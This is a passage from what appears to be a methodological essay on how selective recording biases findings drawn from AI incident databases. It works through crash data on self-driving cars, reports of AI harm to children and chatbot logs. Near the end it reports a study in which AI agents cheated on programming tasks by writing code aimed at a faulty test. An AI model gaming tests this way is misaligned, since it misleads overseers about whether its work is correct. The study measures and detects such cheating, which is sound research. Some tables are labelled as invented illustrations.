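| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in the American reports, and 22 appeared in neither source. This suggests both sources miss many devices with known problems. But a recall is an imperfect measure of failure, since a manufacturer may recall a device before it harms anyone. Ren and colleagues also searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports.

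They had too few cases to analyse how factors combine. Splitting the 14 recalled devices in the American reports by two features would leave an average of 3.5 devices in each of the four groups.

A larger study would be difficult because most regulators' databases do not mark which devices use AI (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026, *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*). *From model failure to system harm* reports that the literature on AI in healthcare does not yet contain a single estimate of harm that accounts for the amount of use.

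Without such an estimate, even a dramatic rise in reports is hard to interpret. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), a Reuters story, describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI and at least 100 in the four years after, about nine times as many per year. The AI may have caused harm, but surgeons may also have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, TruDi's current owner told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

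Hospitals could help by tracking devices whether or not anyone reports a problem. ECRI, an American nonprofit, is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

### A direct test

Researchers could measure R for self-driving cars using California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues had 793 of these reports. A researcher could code two factors in each one, such as whether it was dark and whether the collision involved a pedestrian or cyclist, then search for the collision in the AI Incident Database by date, place and company. Database incidents that happened in other states or were not collisions would drop out because they match no official report.

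The table shows what the results might look like. The numbers are invented, apart from the total of 793.

| | Official reports | Also in the database | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, pedestrian or cyclist | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Light, pedestrian or cyclist | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Dark, neither | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| Light, neither | 453 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Odds ratio | 1.26 | 1.67 | |

In this example, R is (0.30 × 0.022) / (0.10 × 0.05), or about 1.3.

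The researcher should also code the recorded collisions a second time, using only the press articles. If a journalist does not mention that it was dark, the second coding will miss it. Comparing the two codings would separate errors caused by missing details from errors caused by selective coverage. Several people should code the collisions, because they may disagree. When Mengesha and colleagues had three people judge whether database incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars, the average kappa between them was only 0.56.

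The main weakness of this test is the small number of matches. Even if each of the 75 press incidents matched a different official report, fewer than one report in ten would have a match. With the 40 matches in the example, the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 0.4 to 4.5. The test could therefore detect a fivefold error, like the one that arises when only a combination of factors is newsworthy, but it would probably miss a twofold error. Researchers could get more matches by searching newspapers directly or by adding the federal crash reports, though a newspaper search would measure selection by the press, not by the database.

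The result would apply only to self-driving cars. For chatbots, researchers would have to get the fuller list of failures from company logs and code each failing conversation by its length and the user's age. Even then, the six individual self-harm cases that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025 would be too few to give a useful estimate of R.

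## Which published findings from AI incidents are open to this error?

Selective recording affects some types of findings more than others. It distorts an odds ratio between two factors only if R differs from 1. A share, such as the percentage of incidents that involve malicious use, is more easily distorted, because it is correct only if every kind of failure is equally likely to be recorded. Selective recording does not distort a description of the recorded cases themselves.

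### Self-driving cars at dusk and in turns

One widely repeated association comes from crash reports. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at or near the same place, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. They looked for differences in weather, light, the car's movement before the crash, the type of crash and the injuries.

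The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). Most other odds ratios were below 1, including 0.34 for rain and 0.17 for broadside crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding concluded that automated cars are safer than human drivers in most situations but not in these two. Quartz reported that self-driving cars were "five times more likely to crash in low light conditions". *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) also presents the two figures as the odds of being in a crash.

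The data cannot show this. In an ordinary case-control study, the cases have a disease and the controls do not, but here both groups had crashed. The figure of 5.25 therefore describes how the light differed between two sets of crashes. If A is an automated car and B is dawn or dusk, the formula gives

5.25 = odds ratio in miles driven × F × R.

The odds ratio in miles is above 1 if automated cars do a larger share of their driving at dawn and dusk than human drivers do. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement gives miles by year but not by light or manoeuvre, so nobody can calculate this ratio from the study. Matching on time of day helps but does not control for season, and in California 6 pm is dark in December and bright in June.

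Even if the miles and the reporting were balanced, so that F was 5.25, automated cars might still crash less often than human drivers at dusk. F would mean only that their crash rate, relative to the human rate, was 5.25 times as high at dusk as in other light. If they crashed at a tenth of the human rate in other light, they would crash at about half the human rate at dusk.

Studies that include mileage show how much this matters. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below the human rate. If each figure held in ordinary light and F was 5.25, Waymo's rate at dusk would be 0.95 times the human rate on the first figure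 and 1.7 times on the second. We cannot tell from the odds ratio alone which is right. Scanlon and colleagues found a lower injury crash rate for Waymo in every period they examined, but did not separate out dawn and dusk.

The reassuring half of the result has the same problem. Springer Nature said in a press release, carried in Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, that automated cars had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most scenarios. But all the odds ratios would have been the same if automated cars had crashed ten times as often in every condition. The low figure for rain could arise simply because companies keep their cars off the road when it rains.

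Differences in reporting could also distort the odds ratios. California makes companies report even trivial collisions, whereas the human crashes come from police records, which omit many minor ones. The fraction omitted probably varies by type of crash, so the omissions wouldn't cancel out in the odds ratios. Teoh and colleagues read reports of automated crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of all crashes, 72% of broadside crashes and 7% of crashes while backing up. If human drivers follow this pattern and companies report everything, R is about 0.3 for broadside crashes and 3 for backing crashes. Reporting could then explain much of the odds ratio of 0.17 for broadside crashes.

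The unmatched figures are also puzzling. In the supplement, 14 of the automated crashes (2.6%) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of about 35,000 human crashes. That is an odds ratio of 0.51, while the published one is 5.25. For turning, the shares are almost equal, at 10.8% and 10.5%. The human shares cover the whole sample, not just the matched controls, so matching may explain the difference. But unless adjusting for the other variables in the model raised the odds ratio, 5.25 would mean that only about 0.5% of the matched controls crashed at dawn or dusk. The article does not explain the reversal.

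Some of it may come from those other variables. The model adjusts for how badly people were hurt, which is a result of the crash and may therefore act as a collider. It also has separate terms for going straight, backing, entering a lane and running off the road, so the figure for turning compares turning only with the remaining movements, such as changing lanes or standing still.

Abdel-Aty and Ding concede that they are not comparing "accidents and non-accidents", and that direct comparison is "still not viable" because the two kinds of car differ so much in numbers and in amount of use. Their data still support their conclusion that the two sets of crashes are distributed differently, at least for reported crashes, but don't support their statements about which car is more likely to crash.

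No formal critique of the study appears to have been published. An engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) regretted the lack of detail about the driving systems but did not mention the missing mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that crash reports collected for regulators cannot establish comparative risk without a measure of use.

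### A crash comparison with a narrower claim

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also compares crashes with crashes, but says that this cannot show which kind of car crashes more often. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes of human-driven cars, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large depending on the definitions. This seems to contradict the earlier result on turning, but Jang considers the two not directly comparable because the newer study covers only driverless operation and separates this kind of turn from others.

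Jang also tested whether patterns held when the rule for including crashes changed, and several did not. One rule kept a crash if it caused an injury beyond a minor complaint, set off an airbag or led to either vehicle being towed. Under that rule, backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human-driven cars' crashes. When Jang counted a tow only if the other party's vehicle was towed, no backing crashes by driverless cars remained. The share of same-direction sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

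This is probably because companies tow a robotaxi whenever it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full set of reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159. Selecting crashes that involved a tow therefore includes minor crashes when the car is automated but usually not when a person is driving. When Jang changed the filter, the association disappeared or reversed, which shows the effect of selective recording.

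### Which failures harm children?

Jiao and colleagues make claims about shares of incidents as well as associations. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents they studied, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident. The most common harms to individual children were to dignity and identity (475 incidents, mostly sexualised images) and to mental health (409).

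The study attributes 779 incidents to how people and organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's own behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. Model failures are therefore only 15% of the total, which supports its argument that model testing alone cannot protect children.

That percentage depends heavily on what gets reported. A tutoring program that teaches a child a wrong fact is unlikely to make the news, but pupils circulating fake nude pictures of classmates are very likely to. If the other kinds of failure were 5.8 times as likely as model failures to be recorded, the two would be equally common in reality. Nobody has measured this ratio, but 5.8 does not seem far-fetched.

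The associations behind the paper's policy priorities are weaker than they look. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's totals, shows how many incidents would have both the failure and the harm if the two were unrelated.

| Failure and harm | Incidents with both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Violated norms of the setting; dignity and identity | 147 | 142 |
| Violated norms of the setting; psychological | 117 | 122 |
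| Overreliance or misleading design; psychological | 49 | 45 |
| Violated norms of the setting; sexualisation or exploitation | 138 | 134 |
| Malicious use; sexualisation or exploitation | 100 | 77 |
| Breach of rules or governance; sexualisation or exploitation | 78 | 76 |
| Violated norms of the setting; public safety | 85 | 89 |

Only malicious use is clearly associated with a particular harm (odds ratio 1.7, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.3). The other counts are high because the failures and harms are each common, not because they tend to occur together. For example, the odds ratio between companion-style design and psychological harm is only 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7).

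Companion-style design could still harm children's mental health. A slow decline in a child who talks to a chatbot every night may never be recorded as an incident, which could hide a real association. Coding only one primary failure per incident could also hide one. Conversely, the link between malicious use and sexual images could come from an R of 1.7 if that combination is especially newsworthy.

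Jiao and colleagues concede much of this. They use "prevalence" to mean only frequency within their collection. They also treat every finding about failure types as provisional, because the coders' agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions.

This error does not invalidate the individual cases. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard that depends on the victim's age or behaviour as a user could have protected them. The case shows that such safeguards fail to protect some children, but it does not show how often this happens.

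### Who is harmed by generative AI?

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC but left out the OECD monitor, because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, compared with 56 for hallucination, in which a system presents falsehoods as facts. Most incidents harmed someone other than the user, such as the subject of a deepfake.

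Li and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. In that study, Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself.

That explanation is plausible, since a deepfake almost always has a victim who did not make it. But uneven recording probably exaggerates the pattern. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, whereas someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad. If malicious uses were five times as likely to be recorded as other failures, their true share would be 12% rather than the recorded 40%.

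The coding may exaggerate it further. When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by how many people could be affected. This rule favours harm to society over harm to a single user. The earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, while Li and colleagues did so by hand, so some of the contrast may also come from this difference in method.

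Unlike Jiao and colleagues, Li and colleagues recorded every failure that contributed to an incident, so they can study combinations. Hallucination and improper use often appeared together when lawyers or litigants gave courts false information. Li and colleagues explain that the harm required both. An invented citation never reaches the judge if the lawyer checks it, and nobody notices that a lawyer failed to check when the citations are real.

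This makes failure a collider of the "and" type, and F is very large. The two factors would appear together in these court cases even if careless lawyers received no more false citations than careful ones. The pattern is still useful because it shows that preventing either failure would have prevented the harm, but it doesn't show whether carelessness and hallucination are associated in everyday legal work.

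Li and colleagues warn that their data are probably not representative. They expect well-understood and sensational harms such as deepfake impersonation to be overreported, and secret use of AI at school or work to be underreported. Their list of harms and failures is still valid, because each entry needs only one real example. But this bias makes their ranking of those harms by frequency unreliable, along with their inference that people who never chose to use generative AI bear most of its harm.

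### Do developers warn about the wrong risks?

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared incident records with about 460,000 model cards, in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. The developers wrote mainly about technical problems such as bias, but wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the AI Incident Database.

The finding about the cards does not depend on how incidents get recorded. If developers rarely mention fraud, and at least some fraud has occurred, the cards omit a real risk. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on both what developers choose to write and what journalists choose to report.

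Suppose fraud makes up 5% of all failures, and the database records 4% of frauds but only 0.5% of everything else. Fraud would then make up about 30% of the records. Developers who gave it 5% of their warnings would seem to be neglecting it, even though 5% is its true share of failures.

The two collections also count different things. A popular voice-cloning model and a student's experiment each have one card, but the first may be involved in thousands of frauds and the second in none. A low share of cards that mention fraud might therefore be appropriate if few models are useful to fraudsters. Judging whether developers overlook the risk would require looking at the cards of the models that fraudsters use.

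### How people respond to reported failures

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) avoids much of the problem by studying what happened after incidents, including how companies responded and whom the public held responsible. It uses 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, and accepts that a database built from news reports is a poor guide to technical failure.

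The public can react only to failures that become known, so the reported cases are the right population for studying public reaction, even though millions of bad chatbot answers are missing. The finding that an identifiable culprit does not always lead to accountability also holds, because the records include cases that show it.

They also conclude that the likelihood of a response depends on who built the system, who was harmed and how badly. This claim about association is less secure, because a response can itself lead to the failure being recorded. An apology or a product withdrawal gives journalists something to write about.

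Suppose companies respond to 30% of failures, whether or not they are famous. The press covers half of the famous companies' failures regardless of the response. It covers 25% of the obscure companies' failures if there is a response and 5% if there is none. Famous companies would then have responded in 30% of recorded cases and obscure ones in 68%, an odds ratio of 0.2. This difference would arise because the press overlooked most of the obscure companies that stayed silent, but readers might conclude that fame makes companies less accountable. Counting only responses that came after the first news report would remove most of this error, provided the editors did not add the case because of the response.

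## Which comparisons with non-failures make a pattern valid?

A list of failures shows how common a factor is when something goes wrong. To learn whether the factor makes failure more likely, an analyst also has to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong. Comparing the two gives the right answer if the comparison meets two requirements:

- The non-failures come from the source population, so each of them could have entered the list if it had failed.
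- A failure has the same chance of entering the list whatever factors were present.

A company can meet the first requirement by drawing a random sample of its sessions. The second is harder to meet, and neglecting it can ruin the result. In the earlier example of 10,000,000 chatbot sessions, factor A is present in 10% of sessions and has no effect on failure. When either factor draws attention, about 2,970 of the 100,000 failures reach the database, and 40% of those have A. An analyst who compares these records with a perfect random sample of sessions gets an odds ratio of 5.9, and may conclude that A makes failure about six times as likely. But the 5.9 reflects only how A affects recording, since the database records 11.8% of failures with A and 2.0% of those without it.

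In general, comparing records with sampled sessions gives

**odds ratio for A = (how much A multiplies the chance of failing) × (how much A multiplies a failure's chance of being recorded).**

This formula does not include R. When the effects of A and B on recording multiply, R is 1, but A still makes recording five times as likely, so the comparison with sampled sessions gives A an odds ratio of 5 even if A is harmless. Measuring the effect of one factor therefore requires recording to be more even than measuring the association between two factors does.

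Feinstein and colleagues reached a similar result for hospital studies. If the cases come from a hospital and the controls from the community, the odds ratio is too high when the factor itself sends people to hospital. If the controls are hospital patients without the disease, the odds ratio is too low. Taking both groups from the community removes the error.

A random audit does the same for chatbot sessions. If a company picks 100,000 sessions at random and checks each one the same way, it should find about 1,000 failures, 100 of them with A. A is then as common among failures as among all sessions, and the odds ratio is 1.

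A complete register of failures meets the second requirement but has no non-failures. In the earlier example, the chance of failing was 9% with both factors, 5% with only one and 1% with neither, yet A looked protective in the register for users with B. Adding a random sample of 10,000 sessions corrects this.

| | Failures in the register | Sampled sessions | Failures per sampled session |
|---|---|---|---|
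| Both factors | 9,000 | 100 | 90 |
| A only | 45,000 | 900 | 50 |
| B only | 45,000 | 900 | 50 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 8,100 | 10 |

The values in the last column are proportional to the true chances of failing. Overall, there are 54 failures per sampled session with A and 14 without it, so A multiplies the risk by 3.9. Among users with B, A multiplies the risk by 1.8. Because the sample contains one session in 1,000, the analyst can also calculate the actual chances, such as 9,000 failures in 100,000 sessions with both factors.

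### Rates per amount of use

The simplest valid design compares failure rates per unit of use. The analyst divides the number of failures with the factor by the miles or sessions with it, does the same for failures and use without the factor, and takes the ratio of the two rates. The analyst doesn't need to examine individual non-failures, but must know the amount of use with and without the factor.

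Self-driving cars are the best example, because American regulators require crash reports and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its mileage. The risk factor here is whether a computer or a person is driving. Teoh and colleagues, from an insurer-funded road safety institute, studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars crashed 1.8 times as often as human drivers.

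That comparison fails the second requirement. For most of the period, Waymo had to report any physical contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted only the 64 of the 372 crashes that they had rated "yes" or "maybe" on whether a reasonable person would report them. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, so which driver looks safer depends on the reporting threshold.

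Teoh and colleagues judged subjectively whether each crash was reportable to the police, but their ratings can be checked against signs of police involvement in the federal data. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes". These percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes rated across all companies, more than the 159 judged reportable, although Teoh and colleagues take them as evidence that their method overstates how many crashes reach the police. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 would have involved the police, and Waymo's rate would still be below the human rate, by 59% instead of 68%.

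Waymo avoids much of this judgement by choosing outcomes that both sides record fairly well. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

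The human figure for injuries includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The other two human figures have no correction, so if anything they are probably too low. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and some reports may not have arrived. Even if the count doubled, the reduction would still be about 90%.

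Insurance claims are recorded through a different process from federal reports and police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. It would be surprising if all three sources had errors that favoured Waymo this strongly.

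The miles must also be comparable. Waymo weights its human benchmark by the parts of each city where its cars drive, but it cannot also weight by time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues compared whole urban areas, and their pooled figure could mislead if Waymo drove mostly in safer cities. Adjusting for city makes little difference here. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 crashes are 67% below that.

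The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. Uneven recording may explain part of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that human drivers' minor crashes are less likely to be recorded in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate is 81% lower in Phoenix and 76% lower in San Francisco, though these figures are based on only about seven and five Waymo crashes, respectively.

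### What critics say about the Waymo comparison

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who doubted Waymo's figures. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues later excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, which partly answers this objection. Even so, 48% of Waymo's crashes in their study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. They had no mileage data by speed limit, so they could not compare Waymo with human drivers on similar roads.

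Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, noted that robotaxis drive about half their miles in California with nobody inside. A smaller share of driverless crashes than human crashes cause injury, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. The effect on Waymo's injury rate is smaller. The Waymo car was occupied in 33 of the 64 crashes and empty in 31. Of these, 15 crashes with an occupied car and 6 with an empty one caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If the share were as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to 29, and Waymo's rate for such crashes would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

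The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, observed that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death. But if Waymo's true rate were one per 80 million miles, two or more would still occur in that distance 47% of the time. The comparison also mixes units, because it counts deaths for human drivers but cars involved in fatal crashes for Waymo, and one crash can involve several cars. According to Waymo's page, 5.9 million police-reported crashes nationally in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing human crashes per mile with crashed robotaxis per mile would therefore make a fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it is. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths would take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo's director of safety research agreed that the company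 had not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

Because software is updated, an average over several years may not describe the version now on the road. Koopman would restart the count after each major update. This would keep the source population the same throughout each count, but leave few miles for judging the newest version.

A comparison of failure rates can be unreliable when failures are rare. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). That ratio was based on three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 for-hire crashes in New York, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 5. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of the three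 Waymo crashes, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio would be 1.0. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions.

The summary on Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers, because it says they are safer than everyday drivers. This is reasonable under the first requirement, since if robotaxis would mainly replace taxis, the relevant human miles are those of taxi drivers. Waymo replies that no public data give both crashes and miles for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

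Most other questions about self-driving cars lack a denominator. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. They also couldn't calculate a crash rate for darkness. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers' crashes, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

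### Sampling controls from logs

A chatbot company knows how many sessions it had, but someone may have to read a conversation to judge whether the user was a child. A case-control study avoids most of this reading. The analyst takes the failures and a small sample of the other sessions as controls, then codes the risk factor only in those sessions.

The analyst first has to decide which sessions can serve as controls. In *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992) recommend drawing controls at random from a complete list of the source population, when one exists, and excluding any case that is not on the list. For example, if a company does not log temporary chats, an analyst who samples controls from its logs should leave out failures in temporary chats, even those made public by a lawsuit.

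Controls can come from all sessions or only from those that did not fail. In the complete register above, sampling from all sessions gives the true risk ratio of 3.9, while sampling only from non-failures gives an odds ratio of 4.0. The two ratios are close because few sessions fail.

Sampling one session per user causes a larger error. Suppose ten light users have one session each and one heavy user has ten. The heavy user accounts for half the sessions but only one of the eleven controls, so anything common among heavy users will look like a cause of failure. Wacholder and colleagues describe a similar error in studies that accept only one child per household, which makes children with siblings of a similar age less likely to become controls.

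The choice of controls can sometimes make up for uneven recording. Wacholder and colleagues say that if the chance of finding a case depends on some variable, the chance of selecting a control should depend on it in the same proportion. For instance, if a company can review conversations only from users who have agreed to it, its controls should come from those users too.

Wacholder and colleagues also discuss controls whose illness looks just like the disease under study until a doctor makes the diagnosis. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a conversation that an automatic check flagged but a reviewer found harmless. Such controls have passed through the same filter as the failures, but they are valid only if the suspected risk factor is unrelated to false alarms. Conversation length would probably not meet this condition, because long conversations are likely to set off more false alarms.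 For the same reason, Wacholder and colleagues criticise the use of women who had undergone dilation and curettage (scraping of the womb lining) as controls in studies of oestrogen and endometrial cancer.

When a product changes quickly, the timing of the controls matters. Suppose a chatbot has a million sessions in each half of a year, and voice mode grows from 5% of sessions in the first half to 20% in the second. Voice mode has no effect on failure, but an update between the two halves cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1% for all sessions. Controls taken only from the second half give voice mode an odds ratio of 0.44, and controls taken evenly from the whole year give 0.78. Controls picked from the sessions under way when each failure happened give the correct odds ratio of 1.

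More controls make the estimate more precise, but each additional control helps less than the last. When a factor has no effect, the variance of the log odds ratio is proportional to 1 + 1/m, where m is the number of controls per failure. Going from one control to four narrows the confidence interval by about 21%, and going from four to ten narrows it by only another 6%. If failures are scarce, it's usually better to look for more failures than to add a fifth control.

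The analyst should also code the factor from the same source for failures and controls. If the length of a failed conversation comes from a news report and the length of a control comes from the company's log, the lengths may differ because the journalist counted messages differently.

### The objection to case-control studies in existing databases

*A plea to stop using the case-control design in retrospective database studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) argues against this design when a database already holds everyone's data. The researchers used American insurance claims to repeat two published studies. One had linked isotretinoin, an acne drug, to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. With 122,192 cases and 366,576 controls, they found an odds ratio of 3.5, close to the original 4.4.

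They then ran the same analysis on many other drugs that they were confident do not cause colitis. The odds ratio for each should have been about 1, but nearly all were significantly above 1. Something in the study was making drugs look harmful, so the result for isotretinoin could not be trusted.

Schuemie and colleagues suspect that people who took the drug differed from people who did not, and that a case-control study hides this difference. For example, 2.4% of the people who took isotretinoin had high blood pressure, compared with 15.5% of the rest. Adjusting for such differences is risky because the study works backwards from the diagnosis, so an illness recorded before the diagnosis may itself be an effect of the drug. When Schuemie and colleagues instead compared periods on and off the drug within the same patients, which requires only the cases, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the harmless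 drugs showed much less bias. They also point out that sampling controls throws away data that cost nothing extra to use.

Researchers typically respond that the two examples were poorly designed and that a change such as better adjustment would have fixed them. Schuemie and colleagues answer that anyone who believes this should demonstrate it with harmless drugs of their own. They concede that the design can give unbiased results in principle, and that it may be completely justified outside such databases, where it saves the cost of collecting data.

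Their results do not show that sampling controls caused the bias. If people who take a drug differ from those who do not, comparing everyone in the database will be just as misleading unless the researchers adjust for the difference. In the chatbot example, 10,000 sampled sessions and all 10,000,000 both give a risk ratio of 3.9. The better results came from a design that compares each patient with themselves, which removes the effect of any difference between people that stays constant over time.

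For AI logs, the choice therefore depends on how much work it takes to measure the factor. Software can count the messages in every session, so a study of conversation length doesn't need to sample controls. Sampling makes sense if people have to read transcripts to judge the user's age. In either case, the analyst can run the same kind of check with a factor that should be harmless. Choosing a dark colour scheme cannot plausibly make a chatbot encourage self-harm, so an odds ratio well above 1 for dark mode would suggest differences between users or uneven recording.

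### Random audits

Neither rates nor sampled controls can correct a selective list of failures. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, call for denominators and for logs of near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they took effect. But logging near misses can create a new error. In their invented example of automated lending, 30 of every 1,000 credit decisions involve a failure, and human reviewers catch 85% of these. Suppose the lender logs every catch, and complaints later reveal a fifth of the failures that got through. The log will contain about 26 failures per 1,000 decisions with human review and 6 without it. Review would seem to make failures more than four times as common because more of them are recorded.

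An audit avoids this by checking every sampled session in the same way. The auditor draws sessions at random, whether or not anyone has flagged them or complained. Whoever checks them should not know which factors are under study, or at least which sessions have them. The auditor then compares the failure rates of sessions with and without each factor.

The main difficulty is that an audit must be very large to find enough failures. If 1% of sessions fail, an audit of 100,000 finds about 1,000 failures, but only 10 with both factors in the running example. If one session in 100,000 fails, the same audit finds about one failure. An approach that requires less reading is to run an automatic detector on every session, then have people read all the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest. If they read a tenth of the unflagged sessions, each failure they find there counts as ten.

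Vaid (2026) used a similar procedure in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* to find out whether AI agents cheat on programming tasks. A program checked every submission for signs of cheating. Language models that did not know which condition each submission came from then read all the flagged submissions and a random 10% of the others. Only flagged submissions counted as cheating, so the random 10% served to check for missed cases. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

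A single detector may still catch a larger share of failures in some kinds of session than in others. If it catches 90% of failures in short conversations and 60% in long ones, the risk of long conversations relative to short ones will look a third lower than it is. Reading unflagged sessions of both kinds would reveal this. False alarms also distort the result when failures are rare. If the detector flags 1% of good sessions, the risk ratio of 3.9 in the running example drops to 2.7, unless reviewers remove the false alarms.

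### Randomised tests

An audit can show that a factor and failure occur together in real use, but the factor may not be the cause. For example, people who have long conversations with a chatbot may already be more distressed. A randomised test removes such confounders because the experimenter assigns the factor to trials at random.

An experimenter can test two factors by running equal numbers of trials with both, with each one alone and with neither, then checking every trial for failure in the same way. The equal groups make the odds ratio in the source population 1, and the uniform checking makes R equal to 1, so the odds ratio among the failures is F. With 1,000 trials per group and the failure chances above, the expected numbers of failures are 90, 50, 50 and 10. F would be 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.76. Unlike a register, the test also gives the four failure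 rates, which would show that neither factor is protective even though F is below 1.

Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments show the difference that assignment makes. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. In some experiments agents could also see a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

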